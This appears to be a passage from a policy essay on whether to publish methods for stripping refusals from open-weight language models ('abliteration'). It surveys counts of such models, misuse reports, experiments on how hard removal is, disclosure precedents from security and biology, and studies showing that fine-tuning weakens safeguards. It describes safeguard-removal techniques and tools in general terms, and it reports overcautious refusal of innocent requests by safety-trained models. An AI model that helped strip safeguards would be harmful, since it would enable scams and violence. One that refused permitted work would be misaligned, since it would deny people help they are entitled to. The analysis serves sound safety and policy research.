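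Abliteration may also have replaced older methods. WXXI News cites research by NCITE, a counterterrorism consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that abliterated models on Hugging Face now outnumber those whose guardrails people removed in other ways. Some people who uploaded abliterated models would otherwise have uploaded retrained ones, so their uploads raise the count of abliterated models without adding to the supply of unrestricted ones.

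A count of uploads also includes many near-duplicates. People upload the same model in several sizes and compressed formats, and researchers make modified models in batches. Young's study alone produced 46 of them, 41 of which other people can download. One person made them all from only ten original models to compare methods.

### Is one publisher enough?

Nanda's argument that one determined person can remove a model's safeguards for everyone else is the most important for judging whether further publication matters. If it is right, once a few people know how to remove safeguards, telling a thousand more adds very little, because those few can supply everybody with the modified model.

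Much of the evidence fits this argument. Modified versions of popular models appear within days, and three of the abliterated models Nanda looked at had each been downloaded more than 100,000 times. Young found that other people had already removed the safeguards from nine of his ten original models. Hosted access strengthens the argument, because a single company can now serve customers who have neither the skill to alter a model nor the hardware to run one.

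But the argument assumes that the one publisher exists. Suppose that *n* people are able to strip a particular model, and that each of them independently has a probability *p* of doing so and uploading the result. Then:

chance of at least one upload = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

These figures are invented. If 1,000 capable people each have a 1% chance of uploading a popular model, at least one upload is practically certain, so a tool that increases the number of capable people to 10,000 makes almost no difference. For an obscure model, each person's chance might be 0.05%. The chance of at least one upload is then about 39% with 1,000 capable people and over 99% with 10,000.

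Under this simple model, making safeguards easier to remove matters little for popular AI models but a great deal for those few people want. That is somewhat reassuring, because an attacker will usually want a capable, popular model too. It is less reassuring for specialised models, such as those trained for biology, which might interest very few hobbyists and one dangerous group.

When more people can remove a model's safeguards, the first unrestricted version is also uploaded sooner, and users probably get a better one because they can choose between several attempts. Neither effect changes whether an unrestricted version eventually exists. An earlier upload might still matter if developers or governments use the first weeks after a model's release to prepare.

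The publisher also needs a site to host the model. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, and in early October 2026 it took down a modified model that its maker explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered other models without safeguards, and that other uploaders continued to advertise theirs for cyberattacks. Hugging Face didn't tell him why it had removed only that model.

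Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves. But he told Stokel-Walker that this differs from offering the finished models to everyone on a mass scale. His distinction seems right, and it follows from Nanda's own argument. If one upload can supply everyone, uploading a modified model matters far more than publishing another paper on a known method, and a platform that removes the upload can do more good than a researcher who withholds the paper. The developer of the automated tool evidently expects platforms to try, since he told NPR that he was working to keep the tool available if they started removing abliterated models.

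### From uploads to attackers

In *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, Orr (2026) writes of thousands of dangerously altered models with millions of downloads. Orr is the chief technology officer of Alice, which sells protection against this kind of danger. Even if the figures are right, they don't show how many people used the models or what they did with them. An uploaded model may have no users, and download counts can include repeat downloads by one person and downloads by automated systems.

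People have many harmless reasons to want a model without guardrails. Ordinary safety training makes models refuse some innocent requests, and many customers complained about this when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. Young tested his modified models on 350 harmless prompts, and these mistaken refusals fell significantly in 41 of the 42 main models. Schwartz accepts that security researchers have legitimate uses for models without guardrails, and Samuel Hunter of NCITE suggests that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Several people on X said they had used abliterated models to make pornography.

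Most of the direct evidence of malicious interest is anecdotal. WXXI News reports two cases. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. According to Alice, a user on a cybercrime forum asked how to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another user recommended the automated removal tool.

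The first case doesn't show that the claim was true or that the model was abliterated. The second comes closer to supporting the case for restraint, because one user had a criminal purpose and didn't know how to get a compliant model, and another user told them. The second user gave them the name of a tool, which is much more useful to someone who wants to make scam calls than a paper about the internal activity of language models would be. It isn't known whether the first user ever ran the tool or made the calls.

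*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (August 2025), a study of unrestricted models in cybercrime, cites earlier research showing that criminals increasingly build malicious services on such models. Customers pay for the service and never handle the model. This is better evidence than a forum post that criminals want unrestricted models. But it doesn't show that the refusal-direction paper gave them something they lacked. The study came out before the automated tool became widely popular, and unrestricted models include some made without abliteration.

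There are more cases involving terrorism, but no clear link to modified models. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism and wrote *Guardrails Under Test*, reports that the organisation's tracker lists more than 30 cases in which AI gave operational help with a real plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 tools and were connected with more than 70 deaths. Hadley doesn't claim that any of the tools were models without guardrails, and his organisation has otherwise found little sign of terrorists using such models.

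Ordinary models may have been good enough for attackers. The pilot of Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark covered nearly 2,500 graded responses from 27 models, two of which had no guardrails. Models complied with 17% of requests that stated an intention to cause harm, and with 42% of otherwise identical requests that gave research as the reason. The two models without guardrails complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Removing guardrails therefore makes a model much more reliable for an attacker, but an attacker who is willing to lie and try again can often succeed without removing them.

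Hadley also tested the common objection that models only repeat what is already on the internet. For each request, his team used software to collect what a competent person could find online in a comparable time, then compared it with the models' answers. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public material. This answers the objection for some requests, but it doesn't show how often the extra help would matter to someone planning an attack. At least 13 of those 15 models still had their guardrails, since only two of the 27 lacked them.

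The lack of recorded attacks with modified models is not very reassuring. Anthropic recently reported that over eight months it had detected several attempts to use Claude for work on biological weapons and on software for conventional ones such as guided rockets. It could detect them because Claude runs on computers where Anthropic can monitor its use. Nobody monitors a model on a private computer, so the published record would contain more cases involving hosted models even if attackers used both kinds equally. Hadley argues that a private copy without guardrails would suit terrorists very well, because they have historically favoured cheap, simple and accessible technology. That is a good reason to expect such use in future, but it does not show that such use is already common.

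### Does old knowledge still work on new models?

People who say the knowledge is already public usually mean the method, but an attacker also needs that method to work on a model capable enough to be useful. An unrestricted model from 2026 can do far more than one from 2023. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic found GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. If developers had learned to make refusals harder to remove, old papers and old modified models would be weak evidence of what attackers can get now.

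There is no sign of this in GLM-5.3. Anthropic researchers abliterated it and tested the result on three public tests of whether models refuse dangerous requests. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) reports that the original scored about 90% on all three, while the altered version scored 3%, 2% and 12%. Anthropic saw no significant loss of capability. Anthropic competes with the developers of open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that their safeguards are weak. But the Palo Alto start-up, which had the opposite interest, had already removed refusals from the same model.

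One model isn't enough to establish a trend, but the developer of the automated tool has claimed that there is one. He says abliteration based on the refusal direction works well on older models but increasingly fails on the latest ones, while his newer method, which doesn't rely on that direction, still works. If he is right, the 2024 paper is slowly becoming less useful to attackers, and each new method restores some of the ability they lose.

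Young tested this claim in November 2026. He took five pairs of open-weight models, each an older and a newer release from the same developer, and removed their refusals with both kinds of method. Every attempt had the same nominal search budget and the same limit on how far the altered model could depart from the original. He gave each altered model 972 harmful prompts and had another AI model judge which answers were refusals. He counted removal as having become harder if the newer model in a pair, once altered, refused more often than the older one.

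Removing safeguards had not become uniformly harder. After removal based on the refusal direction, the newer models refused between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more than their predecessors. After the newer method, the difference ranged from 26 points less to 34 points more. Young had predicted that the newer model would keep more of its refusals under every method, but none of the four main pairs showed this. He estimated in two ways how much results would vary between repeated runs, and only one increase, for direction-based removal in the OLMo pair, exceeded both estimates.

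Results varied widely between runs. Young ran each method only once on the four main pairs, but he repeated the work on a fifth pair of smaller models. There, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. An apparent difference of 14.2 points between the older and newer model disappeared in the second run. No human checked the judge's labels. The study is more useful for ruling out a simple trend than for measuring how well any particular model resists safeguard removal.

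It probably also understates what people can achieve. The unaltered models refused about 80% of the harmful prompts, and Young's main altered versions still refused 31.5%. He also tested eight modified models that other people had uploaded, and these refused only 6.4%. The two groups don't cover exactly the same models, so the comparison is inexact, but Young treats his figures as an upper limit on the refusals that would remain after a more serious effort. His searches on the larger models typically took 18 minutes for direction-based removal and 81 minutes for the newer method, on one high-end graphics processor.

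Older knowledge was clearly not enough in one case. On one of the newer models, the original form of abliteration left refusals about where they had started, but the newer method reduced them. Someone who had read only the 2024 paper might have concluded that they couldn't remove this model's safeguards. The later publication could have given an attacker something the earlier one didn't, so the fact that safeguard removal was already public would not justify publishing it. The failure of one method also doesn't show that the model is resistant.

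Young acknowledges in his ethics statement that creating and releasing models without refusals has both harmful and beneficial uses. He defends the release on the grounds that other people had already published comparable models, but specifies that this means they are available, "not that they are equally effective". He tested other people's versions of five of his ten original models, and found versions of another four but didn't measure how well they worked.

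The qualification matters because a poor modified model and a good one both count as available. Here it mostly favours Young, since the rival models he tested refused much less than his own. An attacker who could already download those models would gain little from his. Young gives two reasons for releasing the models as well as the results: other researchers can't always reproduce an altered model exactly from its settings, and people who build defences need fixed examples to test them on. He kept the models' answers to the harmful prompts private.

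Young withheld all five altered versions of one original model because its licence might forbid him to distribute them. Comparable versions of that model were already public. He found no altered versions of the remaining original model by anyone else, so he couldn't defend releasing his own on the grounds that others were already available. He released five anyway. Anyone who wants them must log in and share their contact details, and the request is then approved automatically. As he acknowledges, this records who asks for the weights without limiting who can get them.

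## What happened when other flaws that could not be patched were published?

People argued about publishing weaknesses long before open-weight models existed, sometimes about products that were hard to repair once in use. Peter Swire, an American law professor who had worked on privacy and computer security in the Clinton White House, tried to work out when, in general, secrecy protects a system. He started from two contradictory slogans, "there is no security through obscurity", which programmers say, and "loose lips sink ships", from a famous wartime poster.

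Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, reconciles them by considering separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. In what he calls the open-source case, disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little, and in the military case the reverse is true. In the information-sharing case it helps both a lot, and in the public-domain case it helps both only a little.

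An earlier draft, Swire (2001), *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The pit works well against the first trespasser but badly after that, because a trespasser who survives remembers where it is and can tell others. The owner can regain the surprise by filling it in and digging another elsewhere. Computer systems mostly face attackers who can try again very easily, so a hidden trap soon stops working.

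### How released weights score

Swire's finished model has five variables. Secrecy is most useful when all five are as the middle column describes.

| Variable | Secrecy helps most when | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| How well the defence stops a first attack | It usually succeeds | Known removal methods often work at the first attempt |
| Number of attacks | There are few | Unlimited, on the attacker's own computer |
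| What attackers learn from each attack | They learn little | They see at once whether the model still refuses |
| Communication between attackers | They can't share what they learn | They can share the modified model itself |
| The defender's ability to change the defence | The defender can change it between attacks | The developer can change only later models |

Released weights do badly on all five, and even worse on the fourth than Swire had in mind. He compared attackers to video game players who post the solution to a difficult level online. Other players still have to follow that solution, whereas a modified model is ready to use.

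Swire always made an exception for passwords and encryption keys, which should stay secret even when everything else about a system is public. Released weights, unlike a hosted service, have no such secrets. Anyone with the weights can find the refusal direction, so it isn't a secret of this kind, though it may look like one.

Some security specialists disliked Swire's approach. Aitel (2004), replying to him on a mailing list for people who publish software flaws, complained that Swire used "attack" both for studying a copy of a program for weaknesses, which a researcher can do as often as they like, and for breaking into somebody's computer. This criticism seems fair for ordinary software, but it matters less for safeguard removal, because the attacker studies the same copy they want to alter.

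Secrecy might still be useful once the attacker has the altered model and wants to harm someone. They can remove a model's refusals a hundred times without anyone noticing, but they can't repeatedly test a bomb or a fraud on its real victims without risk. An author could therefore reasonably report that a model's safeguards can be removed, but not say which dangerous questions it then answered best.

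Attackers' learning may be the hardest of the five variables to judge. In *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack (2004) thought it was harder to judge than Swire allowed, and that defenders who underestimate attackers' learning make bad decisions because they expect an attack to take weeks to work out. Swire had compared the common claim that attackers already know everything to the strongest version of the efficient market hypothesis, in which share prices reflect all information, public or private. Shostack questioned this comparison because attackers only need enough information to act on, and it is hard to know how well the underground market supplies it.

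Swire accepted much of this, and added that if attackers can manage with merely sufficient information, there is less reason to keep quiet. For safeguard removal, what attackers can get is easier to see than it was in 2004, because much of it is on public repositories. People can therefore check whether attackers "already know" how to remove a particular model's safeguards, although they can't see what circulates privately.

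These five variables show that secrecy protects released weights poorly, but not that disclosure helps defenders. Another paper on an old removal method probably belongs in Swire's public-domain case. A new method that works on models that resisted the old ones is closer to the military case. A test result for a newly released model differs from both. Swire thinks disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, nobody can inform them without also informing attackers, and nobody can order them to act. Businesses that use open-weight models fit this description fairly well, provided they can do something useful with the test result.

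### What researchers measured in software

Swire's model has no numbers, but other researchers have tried to measure what attackers do after a software flaw becomes public. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used recordings from 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so attacks on them are easy to recognise. They picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attempts to exploit each one during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. The recordings included attempts to exploit only 44 of the flaws.

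In a comparison of how attacks on different groups of flaws changed over time, publishing a flaw without a patch added about 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and releasing a patch for an already public flaw removed about 0.48. In a second analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between flaws, publication added only 0.11 attacks and a patch added another 0.17. When the analysis also accounted for the time since publication, patching a known flaw again reduced attacks.

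The size of these effects is therefore uncertain, and patches increased attacks in one comparison but reduced them in the other. Publication increased attacks in both. Arora and colleagues think a patch can increase attacks because it shows attackers where the flaw is before many users have installed it. The first attack came an average of 16 days after the announcement when a patch was released with it, compared with 40 days when there was no patch.

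Their theory of attackers' behaviour shows what is missing for open-weight models. In slightly simplified form:

expected successful attacks = attacks launched × share of systems with the flaw × (1 − share of systems patched)

Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all computers have a flaw. If nobody has installed the patch, 100 attacks produce 50 successes. Publicity might double the number of attacks to 200, but if it also persuades 80% of users to install the patch, only 20 succeed, so publication causes more attacks but less harm. With a downloaded model, the computers that matter are the attackers' own, and they stay unpatched, so nothing in this calculation offsets the extra attacks.

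Later work on software found a similar trade-off. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared flaws disclosed fully and immediately with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population, and it raised the risk of an early first attack. In *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, Ransbotham and Mitra (2016) sum up their research by saying that full disclosure leads to attacks but that the activity ends sooner. An earlier end is valuable when it comes from defenders fixing the flaw, but there is no reason to expect an earlier end for a model file that still works years later.

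*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) reports the largest increases. It looked for zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before it is publicly disclosed. It searched the download records of 11 million Windows computers running Symantec's security products for files that Symantec later recognised as malicious. It found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously identified as zero-days. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and 15 of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 computers in that time.

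After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. This is the best evidence from software for restraint in publishing. A few attackers had known about each flaw for months and used it sparingly, and many more began using it once it was disclosed. Anyone who had argued before disclosure that attackers already knew would have been badly wrong about most of them.

The upper figure probably exaggerates the change, though, because Bilge and Dumitras compared downloads of malicious files before disclosure with antivirus detections afterwards. They also think much of the increase came from other criminals reusing exploits that had already worked. Those criminals weren't necessarily acting on the published description, and the study can't separate the effect of the description from that of the working exploits.

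Software attackers have become faster since then. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, identified 432 flaws with new evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2025. For about 32% of them, the evidence dated from on or before the day of public disclosure, compared with about 24% in 2024. Publication can't have caused the attacks that came before it. These percentages cover only flaws with evidence of exploitation, so the share among all published flaws is lower.

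The software studies give good reason to expect that publishing a new way to remove safeguards would attract more attackers, and that nothing like a patch would later reduce their number. They are weaker evidence about the effect of another account of a familiar method, because a zero-day is secret from nearly everyone until disclosure, whereas removal methods and modified models have been public for years. Shevlane and Dafoe's warning about borrowing conclusions from software applies to the harms of disclosure as well as the benefits, so the large increases seen after software disclosures may not carry over to AI either.

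### Locks that open with a master key

Some products outside ordinary software had weaknesses that no remote update could fix. Many offices, schools and blocks of flats, for example, use locks that open with either an individual key or a master key. In January 2003, the *New York Times* reported that Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T Labs, had shown how to work out the master key for a whole building from one ordinary key and access to the lock it opened. The method required little skill and only cheap equipment. His paper, which described it in full, came out in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* that spring.

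Many locksmiths were furious. Some said Blaze had endangered the public, and others said his paper contained nothing new because locksmiths had known the trick for years. Both could be true, as Blaze might have been telling burglars something only locksmiths knew. But people outside the trade wrote to him to say they had known it too, and some had used it. The trick had evidently spread well beyond locksmiths without reaching most of the people whose buildings depended on the locks.

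Blaze argued that secrecy had kept owners from judging what they were buying. A university that knew about the weakness might still choose master keys for convenience, but it could take its laboratories off the master key system. Before publication, AT&T had sent law enforcement agencies a warning that described the technique and possible defences. There was no simple fix, and owners who wanted better protection generally had to buy different locks.

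Nobody seems to have measured whether break-ins increased. A burglary with a copied master key leaves no sign of forced entry, so the lack of a reported wave of such burglaries is weak evidence that the paper was harmless. The case better shows that specialists can know about a flaw for a long time without telling customers. The closest equivalent in AI would be developers who know how easily their model's safeguards can be removed and don't mention it in the model card.

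### A transit card in a Dutch court

The MIFARE Classic is a contactless chip made by the Dutch company NXP Semiconductors, which had sold more than a billion of them by 2008. People used them to pay for travel in London and the Netherlands and to enter offices, including government buildings. The chip's encryption relied on a secret algorithm, whereas cryptographers usually publish the algorithm and keep only the keys secret.

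In December 2007, the researchers Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz described at a hacker conference in Berlin how they had recovered much of that algorithm by examining the chip. In March 2008, a team at Radboud University in Nijmegen announced that it could clone cards. The university had warned the Dutch government and NXP first, and the interior minister told parliament about the risk to public buildings. The team planned to publish the algorithm and the attacks at an academic conference in October.

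NXP asked a court in Arnhem to block the paper's publication. It argued that publishing would be irresponsible because customers needed much longer to replace their systems, and it claimed copyright in the algorithm. The university cited freedom of expression and the public's interest in knowing that the cards were weak. On 18 July 2008 the court refused the injunction. It held that any damage to NXP would come from making and selling a flawed chip, not from the article about the flaws.

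That reasoning deals more with who is to blame for the flaw than with who would be hurt by publication. Transport operators and employers hadn't designed the chip, but they faced the cost of replacing it. They could still respond to the flaw, though. Operators can check a card's balance against central records and block a card that doesn't match, and London moved to a stronger chip around 2010.

The Dutch system changed more slowly. In January 2011, almost three years after the university's warning, the journalist Brenno de Winter showed that he could alter a card's balance with software that had become easy to get, and then travel on the card. The operator started issuing cards with a different chip later that year. By then, publication had made fraud easier because other people had turned the research into tools, much as hobbyists later did with the refusal direction. Publication had also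 given the operator a good reason to replace the card, but the replacement took years even though the operator had money at stake and controlled the card readers.

### A car immobiliser in an English court

An English judge reached the opposite decision five years later. Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham, who had worked on the MIFARE research, and two colleagues at Radboud University studied Megamos Crypto, a chip used in car immobilisers, which stop an engine from starting unless the right key is present. Volkswagen, Audi, Porsche and several other makes used the chip. The team found weaknesses that could let a thief get around the immobiliser, and planned to present a paper in August 2013 that included the chip's secret algorithm.

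They had told the chip's manufacturer nine months ahead, three times the notice that Project Zero gives. But a car maker can't fix such a chip over the internet. Someone has to replace parts in both the keys and the vehicle, one car at a time.

The researchers had obtained the algorithm by analysing a commercial product on sale since 2009. They argued that the information was therefore already available and that the public should know about the weakness. Volkswagen and the other claimants said that the algorithm was confidential, that the product's makers had probably got hold of it improperly, and that publication would help car thieves. Volkswagen offered to accept a version of the paper without the algorithm, but the researchers declined.

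In June 2013 Mr Justice Birss granted an interim injunction that blocked publication until a full trial. He accepted that academic free speech was highly valuable but thought the security of millions of cars mattered more for the time being. He also didn't think that selling a product containing the algorithm made it public, because buyers could use the product without seeing the algorithm and only a skilled person could extract it.

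He was right to distinguish between having a tool and understanding it, but it isn't obvious which helps a thief more. Someone who only wants to steal a car may prefer a tool that hides its workings, while the academic paper would be more useful to someone who wanted to build a better or cheaper tool. A modified model and a paper on safeguard removal differ in the same way, so a court mainly concerned about unskilled attackers would have more reason to restrict the model than the paper.

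The injunction blocked publication of the procedure, but the judgment was public and newspapers covered it widely, so readers learned that researchers had broken the immobilisers in many expensive cars. The attempt at suppression had created what Bostrom called an attention hazard. Drivers knew that there was a problem but not enough to judge how serious it was.

The parties settled, and the paper appeared in August 2015 without one sentence, which described part of the chip's calculations. The delay gave manufacturers two more years to change new models, but it did little for owners of existing cars unless someone replaced the parts. It's hard to say whether removing the sentence stopped anyone, since thieves had other ways to steal cars and theft statistics rarely show which method they used.

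Garcia and other colleagues took a different approach in a 2016 paper on the remote controls that lock and unlock tens of millions of Volkswagen Group cars. They agreed with the company to leave out the cryptographic keys and some details of how they had recovered them. Readers could learn what was wrong and how many cars it affected without getting the values a thief would need. This works when exploiting a flaw requires a small, specific secret that readers don't need to understand the flaw. Removing AI safeguards requires no such secret, so an author who wants to withhold what an attacker needs has to leave out the method itself.

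### Redaction and the influenza papers

Biologists tried to withhold a method in 2011. Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had separately altered H5N1 bird influenza to spread between ferrets through the air. Both wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to spread between humans. H5N1 rarely infects people, but more than half of the confirmed human cases up to then had been fatal. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

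The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions, which would reveal that such a virus was possible, but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The government planned to give those details to scientists and health officials who needed them.

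In January 2012 influenza researchers agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. Experts who met at the World Health Organization in February favoured eventual publication in full. At the end of March, the board changed its recommendation after looking at revised versions of both papers, voting unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

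Several things had changed. Fouchier's revised paper made clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, so the virus looked less dangerous than the first reports had made it seem. Board members heard new evidence, some of it not public, about the risks and benefits. They were told that knowing the mutations could help countries watch for them in wild viruses. The government had also issued a new policy for overseeing such research.

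Officials had also been unable to find a workable way to share the details privately. They needed to decide which scientists around the world should receive the information, get it to them quickly and keep it from spreading further. Export control and freedom of information laws made this harder. The board therefore had to choose between publishing the details and keeping them from people who might use them to prevent a pandemic.

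Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the organisers had arranged the March meeting in a way that favoured publication. The board's change of view came partly from a better understanding of the virus and partly from the failure to set up restricted access, so it doesn't prove that the first recommendation was wrong. If the altered virus had killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, the difficulty of restricting access might not have been enough to justify publication.

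No known attack has drawn on either paper, but this is only modest support for publishing, because very few people have the laboratory skills to use them. The episode suggests that a recommendation to redact is incomplete until someone has worked out who will receive the redacted part and how. It also suggests asking first whether defenders need that part. Health officials looking for dangerous mutations have to know which ones they are, but a company choosing a model doesn't need the method for removing its safeguards, so redaction would do it much less harm.

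### Who owns the product and who gets hurt

Publication is easier to defend in the cases of the lock, the transit card and the immobiliser because the people at risk own or control the vulnerable product. A landlord can change the locks, a transport operator can replace its cards, and a driver can add a steering lock or buy a different car. These measures may be expensive and take several years, but learning about the flaw gives people a reason and a way to protect themselves.

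The likely victims of an open-weight model's misuse are people who receive scam calls, children whose photographs someone turns into abuse images, or the targets of an attack. They have never downloaded the model, so learning that its safeguards can be removed doesn't help them replace it or restore the safeguards.

Influenza is a closer match in this respect, because a virus can infect people who have no connection to the laboratory that made it. They rely on health agencies, vaccine makers and governments to act for them. But the two papers contained new results from a few highly specialised laboratories, so withholding the details might have delayed a dangerous group for years, while withholding another description of abliteration would hardly delay anyone.

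Publication can still protect people from a modified model if it reaches others who can act on their behalf. A bank can change how it confirms a customer's identity over the phone, and a company that makes DNA to order can check its orders and customers more carefully. Both organizations need to know what someone could do with the model once its refusals are gone, but they don't need access to the model or a way to repair it.

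## What does silence cost deployers and regulators?

Companies choosing a model, developers deciding whether to publish one, and officials deciding whether to intervene usually see the model with its safeguards in place. If nobody tells them how easily those safeguards can be removed, they will get some of these decisions wrong. How much detail they need to avoid a mistake depends on the decision.

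### Testing a model with its safeguards on

The most obvious mistake is to underestimate what a model could do in the wrong hands. Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, tried to measure the size of this mistake. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared open-weight models before and after removing their safeguards. They wanted a measure that covered both what a model knows and whether it will tell anyone, so they multiplied two numbers:

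effective dangerous capability = accuracy on dangerous subjects × rate of compliance with dangerous requests

The accuracy figure comes from a public multiple-choice test. Its questions are harmless in themselves but stand in for knowledge that would help someone make weapons. The compliance figure comes from open-ended requests about weapons and cyberattacks, and an automated grader judges whether the model refused. The "safety gap" is the difference between a model's score with its safeguards and its score without them.

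The researchers would have preferred to use a set of realistic dangerous questions with answers written by experts. They didn't know of one, and thought that publishing one could be a serious security risk.

In a hypothetical example, a model that gets 70% of the knowledge questions right and complies with 10% of dangerous requests scores 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. If someone removes its safeguards and it then complies with 95%, it scores 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.67. A larger model might get 85% right but comply with only 5% of dangerous requests. It would score about 0.04 as released, and about 0.81 if it also complied with 95% without safeguards. An official who tested both models as released would think the larger one was safer, although it would be more dangerous if someone removed the safeguards from both.

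The real results followed a similar pattern. In Meta's Llama 3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from around 55% for a model with 1 billion parameters to about 85% for one with 405 billion, and removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%. Most of the original models therefore scored below 0.05 whatever their size, but the altered models' scores grew with size. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same trend in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

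Larger models knew more but also refused more reliably, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Someone who tested only the released versions would have concluded that danger hardly increases with size. One 70-billion-parameter Llama model was an exception and complied much more often than the others even with its safeguards intact. Other studies have also found higher compliance in unmodified models. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, such models complied with an average of 19.2% of unsafe prompts, though the prompts covered different subjects, such as election disinformation.

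FAR.AI's scores are rough. Multiplying the two numbers assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as well as the harmless ones that stand in for them, and if it doesn't, the score is too high. The multiple-choice test also overstates what weak models know. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that choosing the longest answer to each question scores 46% on the same biology test. The smallest Llama model's 55% is therefore weak evidence that it knew much, and the real difference between small and large models may be larger than the difference in their scores.

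Silence can also make officials too strict. An official who has heard that safeguards are easy to remove, but has seen no measurements, may treat a tiny model as if it were as dangerous as a huge one. FAR.AI's results are a reason to focus on large models and leave most small ones alone.

When the study came out in July 2025, developers had published little of this information. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, Meta said it had assessed chemical and biological risks but didn't report its methods or results, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations at all. They found no sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested a model with its safeguards removed. OpenAI published its worst-case fine-tuning test of gpt-oss the following month.

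### What deployers don't find out

Deployers face a different problem from regulators. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can weaken the model's safeguards through its own fine-tuning, but it isn't affected when a stranger strips the safeguards from another copy.

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that training a model further on harmless data can weaken its safeguards. If an insurer trains a model on thousands of polite letters to customers, for example, the new version may refuse fewer harmful requests than the old one, even though the letters are harmless and nobody intends to make the model less safe. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that if a company then offers such a model to the public, malicious users can exploit the weakened safeguards without altering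 the model themselves.

Later work supports the finding and extends it to other safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues tested a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous biology. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles soon made the method ineffective. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) cites several other papers, the latest from 2026, in which harmless training data broke a model's safety training.

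This doesn't happen to every safeguard, however. O'Brien's team also trained models on data that excluded the dangerous biology, and the encyclopaedia articles had no effect on these models' knowledge of it. A deployer therefore can't assume that fine-tuning has or hasn't damaged a safeguard. The company can easily check by running the same refusal tests before and after fine-tuning, but if it has never heard of the problem, it has little reason to repeat them.

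Some deployers want a model without refusals, such as a cybersecurity firm that needs to reproduce attacks. They may assume that removing the refusals changes nothing else about the model. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this assumption on a task unrelated to refusal. He compared the original and abliterated versions of a Gemma model from Google and a Qwen model from Alibaba. Each week for 18 weeks, all four versions received identical briefings and predicted whether each of 60 Polish shares would rise or fall in the coming week. Each version answered every question five times, which made 21,600 decisions in all.

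The original models never refused to make a prediction, so abliteration had no refusals to remove and any difference between the versions was a side effect. The abliterated Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen model 7.4 points more often. When asked to criticise their own decisions, both abliterated models wrote more but used fewer words expressing uncertainty. Average stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in the Gemma model and rose by 0.109 in the Qwen model.

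None of the versions showed any skill at predicting shares. A company that switched to an abliterated model would have got more optimistic predictions, but not better ones, and it could not have used one model's change in confidence to predict another's.

This is a draft by one independent researcher, Fafuła, who tested one task in one language, using modified models from a single maker. He registered three hypotheses in advance and confirmed only the one about optimism. But he was careful about other explanations. When he noticed that one modified model came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions, he discarded those results and reran the test. A company that downloads a modified model might not notice such a fault.

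Ordinary capability tests would probably have missed the optimism too, because a model can answer trivia as well as before and still make different judgements. Dombrowski and colleagues found that abliteration barely changed how well models answered trivia questions, and Anthropic saw no significant loss of capability when it abliterated GLM-5.3.

Fafuła suspects the optimism might be part of a more general positivity. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, the counterterrorism consortium, has a similar impression from dangerous conversations. He told NPR that some abliterated models respond to a bomb plan with bubbly encouragement, which could lead an isolated person further down a dark path. Nobody has shown that the two observations have the same cause.

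### Claims of durability that nobody checks

A developer's claim that its safeguards withstand tampering gives customers a reason to rely on them and officials a reason to allow the model's release. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, show that such a claim can easily be wrong, even when made in good faith.

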